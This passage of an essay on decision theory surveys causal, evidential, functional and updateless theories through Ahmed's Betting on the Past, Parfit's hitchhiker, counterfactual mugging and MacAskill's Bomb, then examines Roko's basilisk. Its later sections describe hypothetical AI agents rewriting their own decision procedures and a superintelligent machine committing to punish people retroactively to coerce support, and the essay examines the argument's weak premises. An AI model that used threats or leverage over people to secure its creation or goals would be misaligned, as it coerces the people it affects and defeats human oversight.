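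The dispute is about the step from premise 2, that the later agent can't affect the earlier choice, to premise 4, that he gains nothing by rewarding or punishing it. That step needs a further principle, such as the principle in causal decision theory that an agent comparing her options should hold fixed whatever she can't affect. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case to show that this principle can lead to bad choices.

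### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie accepts determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. She also thinks she is free to take either bet, meaning that it makes sense for her to deliberate about which to take.

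She can't affect the past, so if she follows CDT, she treats the probability of P as the same for both bets. If that probability is p, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, so Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is.

But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past can't have caused her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. A bookmaker could offer her these bets every day and be certain to win $1 each time she chose Bet 1.

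Ahmed concludes that Suzie should take Bet 2, as EDT recommends, and that CDT is false. He points out that Bet 1 is in effect a bet against the laws of nature. To win the $10, she would have to take Bet 1 after a past that, by those laws, leads to her taking Bet 2.

The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong, and many causal theorists are content to take both boxes there. Ahmed replies that everyone he tried his example on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. Even causal theorists did, and they insisted that their theory didn't really recommend Bet 1. The example also requires only a belief in determinism, which sensible people do hold, and not a belief in a miraculous predictor.

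A causal theorist might answer that Suzie isn't free to choose if determinism is true. Ahmed therefore gives another version in which the past makes her choice likely without fixing it. Let Q be a proposition about the past that is 20% likely given that she takes the first option, and 80% likely given that she takes the second. The first option pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while the second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT favours the first option because it leaves her $2 better off whether or not Q is true. Yet people who take the first option lose 20 cents on average, while people who take the second gain 20 cents.

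If Bet 2 is the right choice, then being unable to affect the past isn't enough reason for Suzie to ignore what her choice would reveal about it. The orchard's owner would then need a further reason to ignore what his payment would reveal about the planter.

### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

The simplest reply is to exclude the impossible outcomes. If Suzie is certain of determinism, she knows she can't win or lose $10, so Bet 1 would lose her $1 and Bet 2 would win her $1. Ahmed answers that a causal theorist isn't entitled to exclude those outcomes. Under CDT, Suzie must consider what would happen if she acted differently while the past stayed the same. If the past leads to Bet 2, she must therefore consider the $10 she would win by taking Bet 1.

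One could also say that Suzie's choice does cause the past, on the theory that a cause is anything an agent can use to bring about something else. CDT would then recommend Bet 2. But every human action would also cause its own causes, however remote. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is still about causation.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, defends Bet 1. He argues that when the case is stated strictly, P is just a fact about the distant past that works like a prediction of Suzie's choice. It would be good news if that prediction had been made, but she has no control over it. He has no strong intuition about the case, but the choice that CDT recommends seems better to him.

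Schwarz thinks people favour Bet 2 partly because they imagine a different case. As first worded, P is the claim that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2. This implies that she takes it, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. The method of payment can cause a similar confusion. If Billy finds out whether P is true by watching which bet she takes, her winnings depend on her act, which she completely controls. CDT recommends Bet 2 in both cases.

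More precise wordings can also mislead. Schwarz imagines a bet that everything is just as it actually is. Nobody could lose that bet. But someone who imagines betting against it imagines a world that differs from this one in at least her bet, and may conclude that she would have won. She has switched from reading "actually" as referring to whichever world she is in to reading it as referring to this one. Schwarz suspects that references to the actual laws of nature can lead to the same mistake in Suzie's case.

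Kment uses a strict version of the case and still agrees with Ahmed. He thinks taking Bet 1 is relevantly like betting that you are not taking that bet. He proposes that an agent should evaluate her options using EDT on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her act, and using CDT on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two results by how likely she thinks each assumption is. On this proposal, Suzie should take Bet 2, and the causal answer is preserved in some versions of Newcomb's problem but not all.

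Other philosophers blame the way CDT evaluates what would happen if someone chose differently. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that if the laws are deterministic, a different choice now would have required either a violation of the laws or a different past. Cian Dorr argues that the past would have been different, and a version of CDT built on his view recommends Bet 2. Schwarz objects that even if Dorr is right, Suzie's choice does not bring about the better past, so it's unclear why the choice should get credit for it.

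### Elga's challenge

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that a causal theorist who is happy with Bet 1 still has a problem. He describes two cases in which an agent either raises her hand or keeps it down. She thinks it more likely than not that a particular deterministic theory is true (proposition D).

In the first case, raising her hand means saying that D is true, and keeping it down means saying that D is false. She cares only about giving the true answer. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

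In the second case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that she raises her hand now. She gains a large amount M if H is true, whatever she does, and also gains a small amount T if she keeps her hand down. This is a Newcomb problem in which the truth of H corresponds to the full box. A causal theorist should keep her hand down, because she can't affect what happened in 1900.

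Elga proved that no theory can give both answers if it ranks each act by its expected value supposing the agent performs it. The proof applies to EDT and the main versions of CDT.

Suppose first that she raises her hand. If D is true, H must be true. Let a be the probability that both are true, and b the probability that H is true and D is false. Now suppose she keeps her hand down. If D is true, H must be false. Let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, and f the probability that both are false.

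1. In the first case, raising her hand gives the true answer with probability a, and keeping it down gives the true answer with probability d + f. Raising it is better only if a > d + f, so a must be greater than d.
2. In the second case, raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. A causal theorist keeps it down however small T is compared with M. This requires d to be at least a + b, so a can't be greater than d.

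*Decision-making under determinism*, an earlier post by Schwarz, explains why the two requirements contradict each other. An agent has no causal control over the laws or the past, so it seems she should hold both fixed. But under determinism, the laws and the past together determine what she does, so she can't hold both fixed and still imagine different choices.

A causal theorist could give up one of the two answers or look for a different kind of theory. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren blame the standard account of counterfactuals and suggest adding impossible worlds, in which the laws can hold even though the agent does something they rule out. Gallow argues more generally, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, that some apparent problems for CDT are really problems for theories of how to suppose that something is so. Elga thinks each option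 has difficulties and does not choose one.

### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts Elga's proof but rejects its assumption that the probabilities are the same in both cases. Fusco argues that when an agent learns what the prizes are, her beliefs about what she will do can change, and her beliefs about any prediction of her choice should then change too.

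She illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the woman would go. At first the woman thinks she has a 75% chance of staying. By CDT, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. Staying looks better, which makes her more confident that she will stay and that the money is in Hoboken.

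In a second problem, a wealthier predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if the prediction was that she would stay. The woman can also collect $5 by going to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, and according to CDT, going is better by $5 whatever she believes. As she sets off, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this and that the $20 isn't there.

The woman began with the same beliefs in both problems, but her beliefs had become different by the time she stayed in one and went in the other. Fusco says the beliefs of Elga's agent change in the same way. In the case about the laws, the agent becomes confident that she will raise her hand and therefore that H is true. In the case about 1900, she becomes confident that she will keep it down and that H is false. Elga's proof rules out giving both answers with one set of probabilities at the time of choice, but the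 agent doesn't have to use the same set in both cases.

Someone might insist that the agent face both of Elga's cases at once, so that she can't have two sets of beliefs. Fusco replies that she would then have a new problem in which the prizes are added together. Suppose the true answer about the laws is worth $2,000 and keeping her hand down is worth $1,000. Keeping it down is no longer always better, because she would give up $2,000 if D is true. CDT therefore allows her to raise her hand. If the true answer were worth only $100, she should keep her hand down.

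This is a good answer to the charge that CDT can't give both verdicts. Its drawback is that what an agent should do may depend on what she expects to do. In the first New Jersey problem, Fusco would allow the woman to stay for $10 or go for $15, since whichever she chooses will look best to her by the time she chooses it.

However, the reply does not change CDT's advice about Betting on the Past. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every probability of P, so no change in Suzie's beliefs about what she will do can make Bet 2 look better. The reply also gives the owner of the orchard no reason to pay, because paying is worth 2 less than keeping his money at every probability that the woman planted.

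### From Suzie's bet to the owner's payment

Someone who thinks that Suzie should take Bet 2 could still deny that the owner should pay. Suzie can't possibly win the $10, but the owner can have an orchard and keep his money if the planter misjudged him. The connection between his choice and the past is only as strong as the planter's prediction was accurate. On Kment's view, the owner should also give weight to that connection only to the extent that he thinks facts outside his influence determine what he does.

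Suzie and the owner also differ in what they know. Suzie doesn't know whether P is true when she chooses, and if she learned that it was, she would also learn that she was going to take Bet 2. The owner can see the orchard and still not know whether he will pay. Once he has seen it, the theory that recommends Bet 2 to Suzie implies that he should keep his money, because paying can't make it more likely that the orchard is there.

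Betting on the Past therefore weakens the causal form of the objection but does not answer the evidential one. It supports paying only if the owner has to decide before he sees the land. In Parfit's hitchhiker and in Roko's argument, the later agent already knows what the earlier agent did, so his own act would give him no new evidence about it. Any reason he has to pay or punish must come from something else, such as the policy he would have chosen before he knew.

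## The reply that an agent should choose policies, not single acts

Once the orchard's owner has seen the trees, he has no reason to pay if he considers only what paying would cause or reveal. The reply is that he should compare policies and carry out the better one, even after he has seen the trees. Suppose the planter predicts him with 90% accuracy. If his policy is to pay whenever he finds an orchard, she plants nine times in ten and he averages 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2. If his policy is never to pay, she plants only when she misjudges him, and he averages 0.1 × 10 = 1.

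The same reasoning favours punishment in the other version of the game. If he sues whenever he finds bare land, and she plants whenever she expects him to sue, he averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9. If he never sues, he averages 1. So if the reply succeeds, a later agent can have reason to punish as well as to reward, provided the earlier agent acts on her predictions.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard example. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and pay the driver. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

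The driver is in the planter's position, and the traveller is in the owner's. Once the traveller reaches the city, paying won't help her. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) therefore keeps the money. So does a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT), because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. If these travellers know how they will reason in the city, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will usually leave them behind.

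Suppose the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't. A traveller who would pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, so her average result is

−(0.99 × $1,000) − (0.01 × $1,000,000) = −$10,990.

A traveller who wouldn't pay survives only if the driver misjudges her, so her average outcome is −(0.99 × $1,000,000) = −$990,000. A traveller who would pay does better by $979,010 on average. With these stakes, she does better whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

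### The same problem with transparent boxes

Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if he predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only that one. She sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave behind the $1,000 in the first box.

Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes here, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems are equivalent.

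| In the desert | Result | With the boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver leaves her behind | −$1,000,000 | The second box is empty and she takes both | $1,000 |
| She reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Both are full and she takes only the second | $1,000,000 |
| She reaches the city and doesn't pay | $0 | Both are full and she takes both | $1,001,000 |

Each result on the right is $1,001,000 better than the one on the left, so the options differ by the same amounts in both problems. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people respond differently because one story emphasises death in the desert and the other money left in a box. The hitchhiker case also has a moral aspect, since a traveller who keeps the money betrays someone who saved her life.

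### Three arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking one box here, which also support paying the driver.

One argument starts from the fact that followers of both CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take one box if they knew in advance that they would face this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding oneself is rational, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had done so. Actual commitments need foresight and may be expensive, and a traveller who collapses in the desert may have had no chance to make one.

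As with the ordinary Newcomb problem, a causal theorist can accept that the commitment is worthwhile without accepting that the act is.

Another argument is that a follower of EDT would pay to avoid information, although economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. If she could see into the transparent boxes, she would take both and average $11,000. If she wore a blindfold, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and average $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

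This is a serious problem for EDT as a guide to planning, but it doesn't show that she should ignore what she sees once she has looked. The information harms her because the predictor foresees what she will do with it. In ordinary bargaining too, a person can lose because others know she has learned something.

The remaining argument is that people who take one box do better, because they nearly always find the second box full, while people who take both nearly always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from this one. They add that anyone should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory (FDT), and that it would be odd if parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

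They claim that FDT does best in what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem and not on how she reaches her decision. They don't claim this for other problems, such as one in which a mind reader rewards people for following EDT.

### From the arguments to a rule

When a follower of FDT compares her options, she still considers possibilities in which the second box is empty, which an agent who sees that it is full would normally disregard. She treats what she sees as the input to her decision procedure, and asks what would follow if the procedure's output for "both boxes full" were to take one box or to take both. If it were to take both, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty, so she would probably never have seen it full.

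A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches the same choice by ranking complete policies. The table gives the average for each of the four policies when the predictor is 99% accurate.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take only that box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only that box | Take only that box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
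| Take both | Take only that box | $10,010 |

The first policy is best, so she leaves the $1,000 behind if she sees a full box and takes it if she sees an empty one.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for choosing policies. Doing whatever looks best after each observation is itself a policy, so an agent who chooses among policies never does worse than one who simply acts that way. She sometimes does much better, because the other agent can't always imitate the best policy. Both comparisons use her beliefs before she makes any observations, and a critic can reply that the traveller at the cash machine no longer has those beliefs.

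### Counterfactual mugging

The hardest case for this rule is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will give the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have given him $100 had it landed tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains all this and asks for the $100.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so a follower of UDT pays. But unlike the traveller in the city, who has already been saved, she gets nothing for her money. She already knows that the coin didn't land the way that would have earned her the $10,000.

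A bet can have the same structure. Suppose a good predictor offers an agent $2 if a coin lands heads in return for $1 if it lands tails. Neither can enforce the bet, and he will pay on heads only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The bet is worth 50 cents to her on average, but she can't get it if she would keep her dollar on tails. Paying after a loss seems less strange here, but most people would explain it by saying that she had agreed to the bet, whereas the agent in Nesov's case made no agreement.

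The rule also needs a standpoint from which to compare policies. In the coin case, the natural choice is the moment before the toss. But the predictor could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, paying if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. The digit could never have been different. The agent will find a policy of paying worthwhile only if she judges it from a position in which she knows about the offer but not the digit, and she may never have been in that position. If she judged the policy by what she believed as a child, she would not know the digit, but she would also be relying on her childhood mistakes.

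Nobody has a settled account of how much of what it knows an agent should disregard. This matters for the orchard's owner too, because if he first thinks about the planter when he sees her trees, he never knew about the game without also knowing its result.

### Intentions, plans and acts

The philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned whether an agent can adopt a policy just because it is profitable. In his 1983 toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a person $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she receives the money before she is due to drink and can keep it without drinking.

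She knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that she therefore can't form the intention, however much she wants the reward. In his view, people intend to do things because they see reasons to do them, and the billionaire has given her a reason only to have the intention.

The traveller in the desert faces a similar difficulty, because the driver checks whether she sincerely expects to pay. If Kavka is right, she can pass this check only if she believes she will have good reason to pay when she reaches the city, and wishing to be a person who pays isn't enough. She would have such a reason according to FDT and UDT, but not according to CDT or EDT.

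David Gauthier had defended a related view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who choose whatever act is best for them at the time, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, even when they could gain by cheating. He assumed that people can judge one another's dispositions better than chance, though not perfectly. Constrained maximisers can then make profitable agreements with one another and exclude straightforward maximisers. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to be disposed to cooperate in this way, it is also rational to act on that disposition.

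His 1994 article "Assure and Threaten" sets a stricter test for carrying out a plan. Carrying it out must leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test, since losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. The owner passes when he pays for the orchard, because he ends up with 8 and would probably have had 0 without the plan.

Gauthier's test rules out carrying out threats that have failed. If the owner threatens to sue but still finds bare land, suing leaves him with −1, whereas he would have had 0 had he never made the threat. By this test he should keep a promise to reward but not carry out a threat to punish, even though a policy of suing had the higher average payoff beforehand. The test also rules out paying in counterfactual mugging, where the agent loses $100 and would have lost nothing without a policy of paying.

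Soares and Fallenstein regard Gauthier as a forerunner of UDT because he advocated choosing among overall policies. But his test takes account of how a plan has turned out, while UDT's test is how well the plan could have been expected to turn out. The two tests therefore give different answers in counterfactual mugging. They can also differ when a later agent would have to punish someone the threat had failed to influence.

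Some causal theorists reject the demand for consistency instead. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may wish to bind herself beforehand and then, if she hasn't done so, act against that wish. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of choice if, by its own standards, people should stop following it as soon as possible. But a causal theorist can reply that the traveller faces one question in the desert, which is what would make the driver take her, and another in the city, which is what to do with her money.

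Part of this dispute may be about words. Everyone agrees that it is better to be a person who pays and that a traveller should commit herself to paying if she can, but they disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational. Still, an uncommitted traveller at the cash machine has to decide whether to pay, and the theories differ on whether she should.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, who defended taking Bet 1 in Ahmed's case, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

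Schwarz thinks FDT gives absurd advice to someone who can already see her situation. If she can see a million dollars in the second box, it seems irrelevant what the predictor would have done if she were a different sort of person. He admits this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

He also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who see a full second box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who see an empty one. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts their better chance of seeing a full box. Schwarz agrees that this is worth counting when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how it performs in a wide range of situations, however they came about.

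Each test presupposes part of the answer. Comparing people who have seen the same thing leaves out any gain from influencing what they see, while comparing people before they have seen anything counts the benefit of being predictable, as the defenders of policies say a test should. So neither group will persuade the other by succeeding on its own test.

Schwarz uses another example to show that FDT can leave its followers worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A follower of CDT in his position would have no children and be happier.

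A reader replied that the example leads to a regress, since the father would have needed the same reason as his son, and so would the grandfather. If everyone in the line used FDT and would otherwise have had no children, it's hard to see how the line began. Schwarz answered that he had not assumed a perfect correlation between father and son, and that he saw no meaningful sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case. Under FDT, the son considers what everyone else who uses his decision procedure would have done, as well as how others respond to his own disposition.

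His more technical complaints concern the impossible suppositions that FDT requires. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If that also held when a follower of FDT imagined her procedure giving a different answer, she could conclude both that the box would be full and that it would be empty. FDT needs a rule to prevent this, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide one. They also don't say whether she should hold the procedure's answers to other problems fixed. If she doesn't, she may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

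Schwarz suggests that agents could also be designed to cooperate by changing what they care about. A traveller who valued keeping her word at more than $1,000 would pay the driver under CDT, and the driver could rely on her. Many people are probably like this, which would explain why paying the driver seems natural without showing that a purely selfish traveller has any reason to do it.

### MacAskill's Bomb

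*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain of the state of the world and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the best result. Under this principle, the traveller should keep her money, the agent with two full boxes should take both, and the owner should keep his 10 units of fruit without paying.

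MacAskill's example is an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that would kill her. A predictor put the bomb there because he predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing it. If he had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, he would have put no bomb in it. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the predictor's failure rate as one in a trillion trillion.

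Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box and burn to death. If her procedure led her to take that box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. Taking the left-hand box would kill her only once in a trillion trillion cases, while taking the right-hand one always costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is therefore the better policy unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks the recommendation is implausible, since she can see the bomb and could save herself for $100.

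Defenders of FDT can reply that she has been extremely unlucky, and that nearly everyone with her policy survives and saves $100. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that if the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, one must take one box in Newcomb's problem. But a critic could accept that assumption and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to ignore a bomb she can see.

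Some defenders go further and deny that the traveller gives up a guaranteed payoff when she pays. If the driver misjudged her, they say, everyone agrees that she should keep the money. If the driver judged her correctly, she cannot reach the city and then not pay, so her real alternative to paying was death in the desert. A causal theorist will answer that she is already in the city, and that keeping the money would just show that the driver misjudged her. The defender objects that she cannot now choose whether the driver reasoned well.

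When the traveller imagines not paying, a causal theorist holds fixed that she is in the city and lets the driver's forecast turn out wrong, while a follower of FDT holds fixed how reliable the forecast is and lets her location change. FDT's approach looks much worse in the Bomb case than in the hitchhiker case, because the agent must give up her life for a policy that usually saves $100. Gauthier's test separates the two cases, because the traveller is better off than she would have been without her plan to pay, while the agent who takes the bomb is far worse off than she would have been without her plan to go left.

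### Causal agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that follows CDT but can change how it decides would sometimes choose to become an agent that pays. Suppose an artificial agent that follows CDT rewrites itself in this way on Monday. If a driver examines it on Tuesday, the rewrite can cause the driver to predict payment, which raises the agent's average result in the hitchhiker problem from −$990,000 to −$10,990. The agent therefore has a causal reason to make itself pay drivers who examine it after the rewrite.

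If the driver uses a scan made on Sunday, a change made on Monday can't affect the prediction. An agent that rewrote itself on Monday to pay this driver too would gain nothing and would lose $1,000 whenever it reached the city. So it rewrites itself to pay people who predict it from information gathered after the rewrite, and keeps refusing people who predict it from earlier information.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Before the copying, the agent has a causal reason to make itself cooperate, like the woman in Oesterheld's donation game. If it doesn't, and each copy can later rewrite itself to cooperate, under CDT neither copy should do so, because its rewrite can't affect the other copy, even though both will make the same decision. The agent's goals don't change, but it judges each choice only by the effects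 that follow it.

In general, they argue, an agent that follows CDT would rewrite itself to act from then on according to what CDT recommends at the time of the rewrite. It would then do well in problems that begin after the rewrite but still do badly in those that began earlier.

They use a case called Retro Blackmail to show that this weakness can persist even when the agent has a chance to correct it. An honest AI researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and can use it to predict the agent. The researcher can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to deactivate it, but will do so only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

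The researcher has to predict whether the agent will use this opportunity to rewrite itself, so an agent that would do so is safe from the virus. But an agent that follows CDT treats the original code in the researcher's possession as separate from itself. It reasons that if the researcher uses that code to predict a rewrite, there will be no virus whatever it does now. If the researcher predicts no rewrite, there will be a virus, and remaining able to pay will save it $50 million. The agent therefore sees no advantage in rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if it were certain the researcher would predict no rewrite, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid rewriting itself.

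An agent that takes the logical connection into account reasons that its original code, when the researcher works through it, will reach the same decision the agent reaches now. The agent therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher foresees this and does not use the virus.

Retro Blackmail shows that choosing policies is not enough. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that selects policies would refuse to pay in a simpler case, in which the agent's policy can still influence the researcher. This version would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it ranks policies only by their effects.

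The orchard's owner is in the same position if the planter made her prediction before he was born, because none of his decisions can then cause her to predict payment. Let h be the probability that she plants. If he ranks policies by their causal effects, paying for an orchard is worth 10h − 2h to him and never paying is worth 10h, so he never pays. The average of 7.2 he began with assumed that her prediction varies with his policy. To have a reason to pay, he must therefore accept both that he should rank policies as if he hadn't yet seen the land and that her prediction depends on his policy in a way that matters for choice even though he can't cause it.

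### Could the later agent be part of the prediction?

The traveller might have a causal reason to pay if the driver predicts her choice by running a detailed simulation of her arriving in the city. The simulated traveller has the same memories as the real one and seems to see the same cash machine, so a traveller who finds herself there can't be sure which of the two she is. If she is the simulated copy, the driver hasn't yet decided whether to rescue the real traveller, and paying will cause the rescue.

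Let s be her probability of being the copy, and suppose she cares only about what happens to the real traveller. If she is the copy, paying saves the real traveller from a loss of $1,000,000. If she is real, paying costs $1,000. CDT then tells her to pay when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which means that s must be above 1 in 1,001. If she also expects the real traveller to pay after the rescue, saving her is worth $999,000 and the threshold becomes 1 in 1,000. In the orchard game, where the planter's help is worth 10 and the payment costs 2, the owner would pay if his chance of being a copy inside her prediction was above one in six.

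This argument avoids both premises the owner would otherwise need. A simulated agent acts before the prediction is complete, so its payment helps cause what the earlier agent does. Agents in recursive joint simulation cooperate for the same kind of reason.

The argument, however, requires the copy to care about the real agent. If the real traveller and her copy each care only about themselves, and the simulation ends at the cash machine, the copy gains nothing by paying, while the real traveller would lose $1,000. The argument also fails if the traveller can tell that she is real, for example because the city contains more detail than the driver could have simulated. She would then keep the money, and the simulation would have predicted her conduct poorly.

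One reply to Schwarz makes a similar suggestion without relying on a literal simulation. On this view, a person who refuses to pay a highly reliable blackmailer should suspect that she is only a hypothetical version of herself, whose refusal explains why nobody blackmailed the real one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version. Soares and Fallenstein are more careful, saying that an agent who chooses by policy acts "as if" it can't tell whether it is real or part of the prediction. A hypothetical person in an argument can't wonder whether she is real, whereas a simulation could contain someone who has experiences and makes a choice.

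Many predictions involve no simulation. The driver in the original story detects lies, perhaps from the traveller's face and voice. The planter might know only that people who inherit orchards usually pay for them. Such predictions can be accurate, but they don't create a copy that the later agent might turn out to be, so they give him no causal reason to pay.

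## Roko's basilisk: the case for retroactive punishment and where it fails

If an agent should carry out the policy that looked best beforehand, it might have reason to punish people for choices they made before it existed. Roko, a LessWrong user, drew this conclusion about a future machine in July 2010. The name "Roko's basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

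### What Roko argued

Roko was criticising coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for artificial intelligence. CEV is a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko imagined a superintelligent machine that had this goal and considered acausal connections when making decisions. Such a machine would expect to do a great deal of good, so it would want people to have created it as soon as possible.

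The machine might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. If people expected this punishment, they would give more. Roko thought the machine would especially target those who had considered his argument, because they could better predict what it would do. He accepted that this would be unjust, but thought a machine that cared only about the total good might do it anyway.

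Roko concluded that nobody should build a machine with this goal. Rob Bensinger's 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes an exchange on this point. A commenter, Gerard, objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute where Yudkowsky worked, and no extra donations. Roko replied that he sided with the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out threats against people who were working to reduce these risks.

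Many later accounts describe the argument as an attempt to get people to donate. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* attributes this description to a logical confusion. Roko claimed that if people built such a machine, it would punish them. Someone who accepts that claim can take it as a reason not to build the machine.

Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the forum for several years. Roko had mentioned that the idea was giving somebody nightmares. In 2014 Yudkowsky explained that he had never thought Roko was right but had feared that some variant of the argument might work, and saw no benefit in spreading it. He also called his outburst foolish. The ban drew attention to the argument. Other users had promptly rejected it, but since they couldn't discuss it, outsiders took the deletion as a sign that they believed it. The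 ban had ended by the time Bensinger wrote.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's article on the basilisk restates the argument with two agents. Alice chooses whether to leave a large sum of money to Bob, a program that will run after she dies, or at least after she has chosen. Bob will do things she likes if she left him the money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice is certain that Bob will exist one day, and she knows what he will do because she has read his source code, so she seems to have good reason to leave him the money.

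If Bob followed causal decision theory (CDT), Alice would see from his code that he wouldn't bother to punish her. But if he follows timeless decision theory (TDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT), he can recognise that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his code in her head. The same procedure produces both her prediction and his conduct, so he can treat her choice as depending on his decision to punish.

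Bob is in the position of the orchard's owner who sues when he finds bare land. The difference is that the planter only had to predict a neighbour, whereas Roko's readers would have to predict a superintelligent machine that nobody has built. To apply the argument to them, one needs at least these premises:

1. A machine that punishes in this way will probably exist.
2. Its goals would allow it to do people serious harm.
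3. Once it exists, it will still have reason to punish them for what they did earlier.
4. Whether people help depends on whether it would really punish them.
5. People can tell what the machine would want them to do.
6. The machine can harm them, or someone they care about, even if they died long before.

Even if all six were true, people would also have to give in to the threat, and it is a separate question whether a rational agent would.

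### Who would build it, and what it would be willing to do

The first premise is weak because hardly anybody would want to build such a machine. People might each help out of fear that everyone else is helping, but only if they first expected the others to build a machine that punishes, when they could build one that doesn't. One participant in a later discussion pointed out that it would be odd for people to coordinate on such a menacing goal. A machine could still turn out this way by accident, so the objection makes the premise less likely but doesn't refute it.

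Yudkowsky denied the second premise for the machine that Roko described. He thought it obvious that no machine with CEV as its goal would carry out such a punishment, because torture and blackmail conflict with the common human values that it would faithfully pursue.

That is a good answer to Roko's case against CEV. But a defender of the basilisk argument can avoid it by dropping the assumption that the machine is benevolent. Most people who now worry about the basilisk imagine a machine that wants to exist so that it can pursue some other goal.

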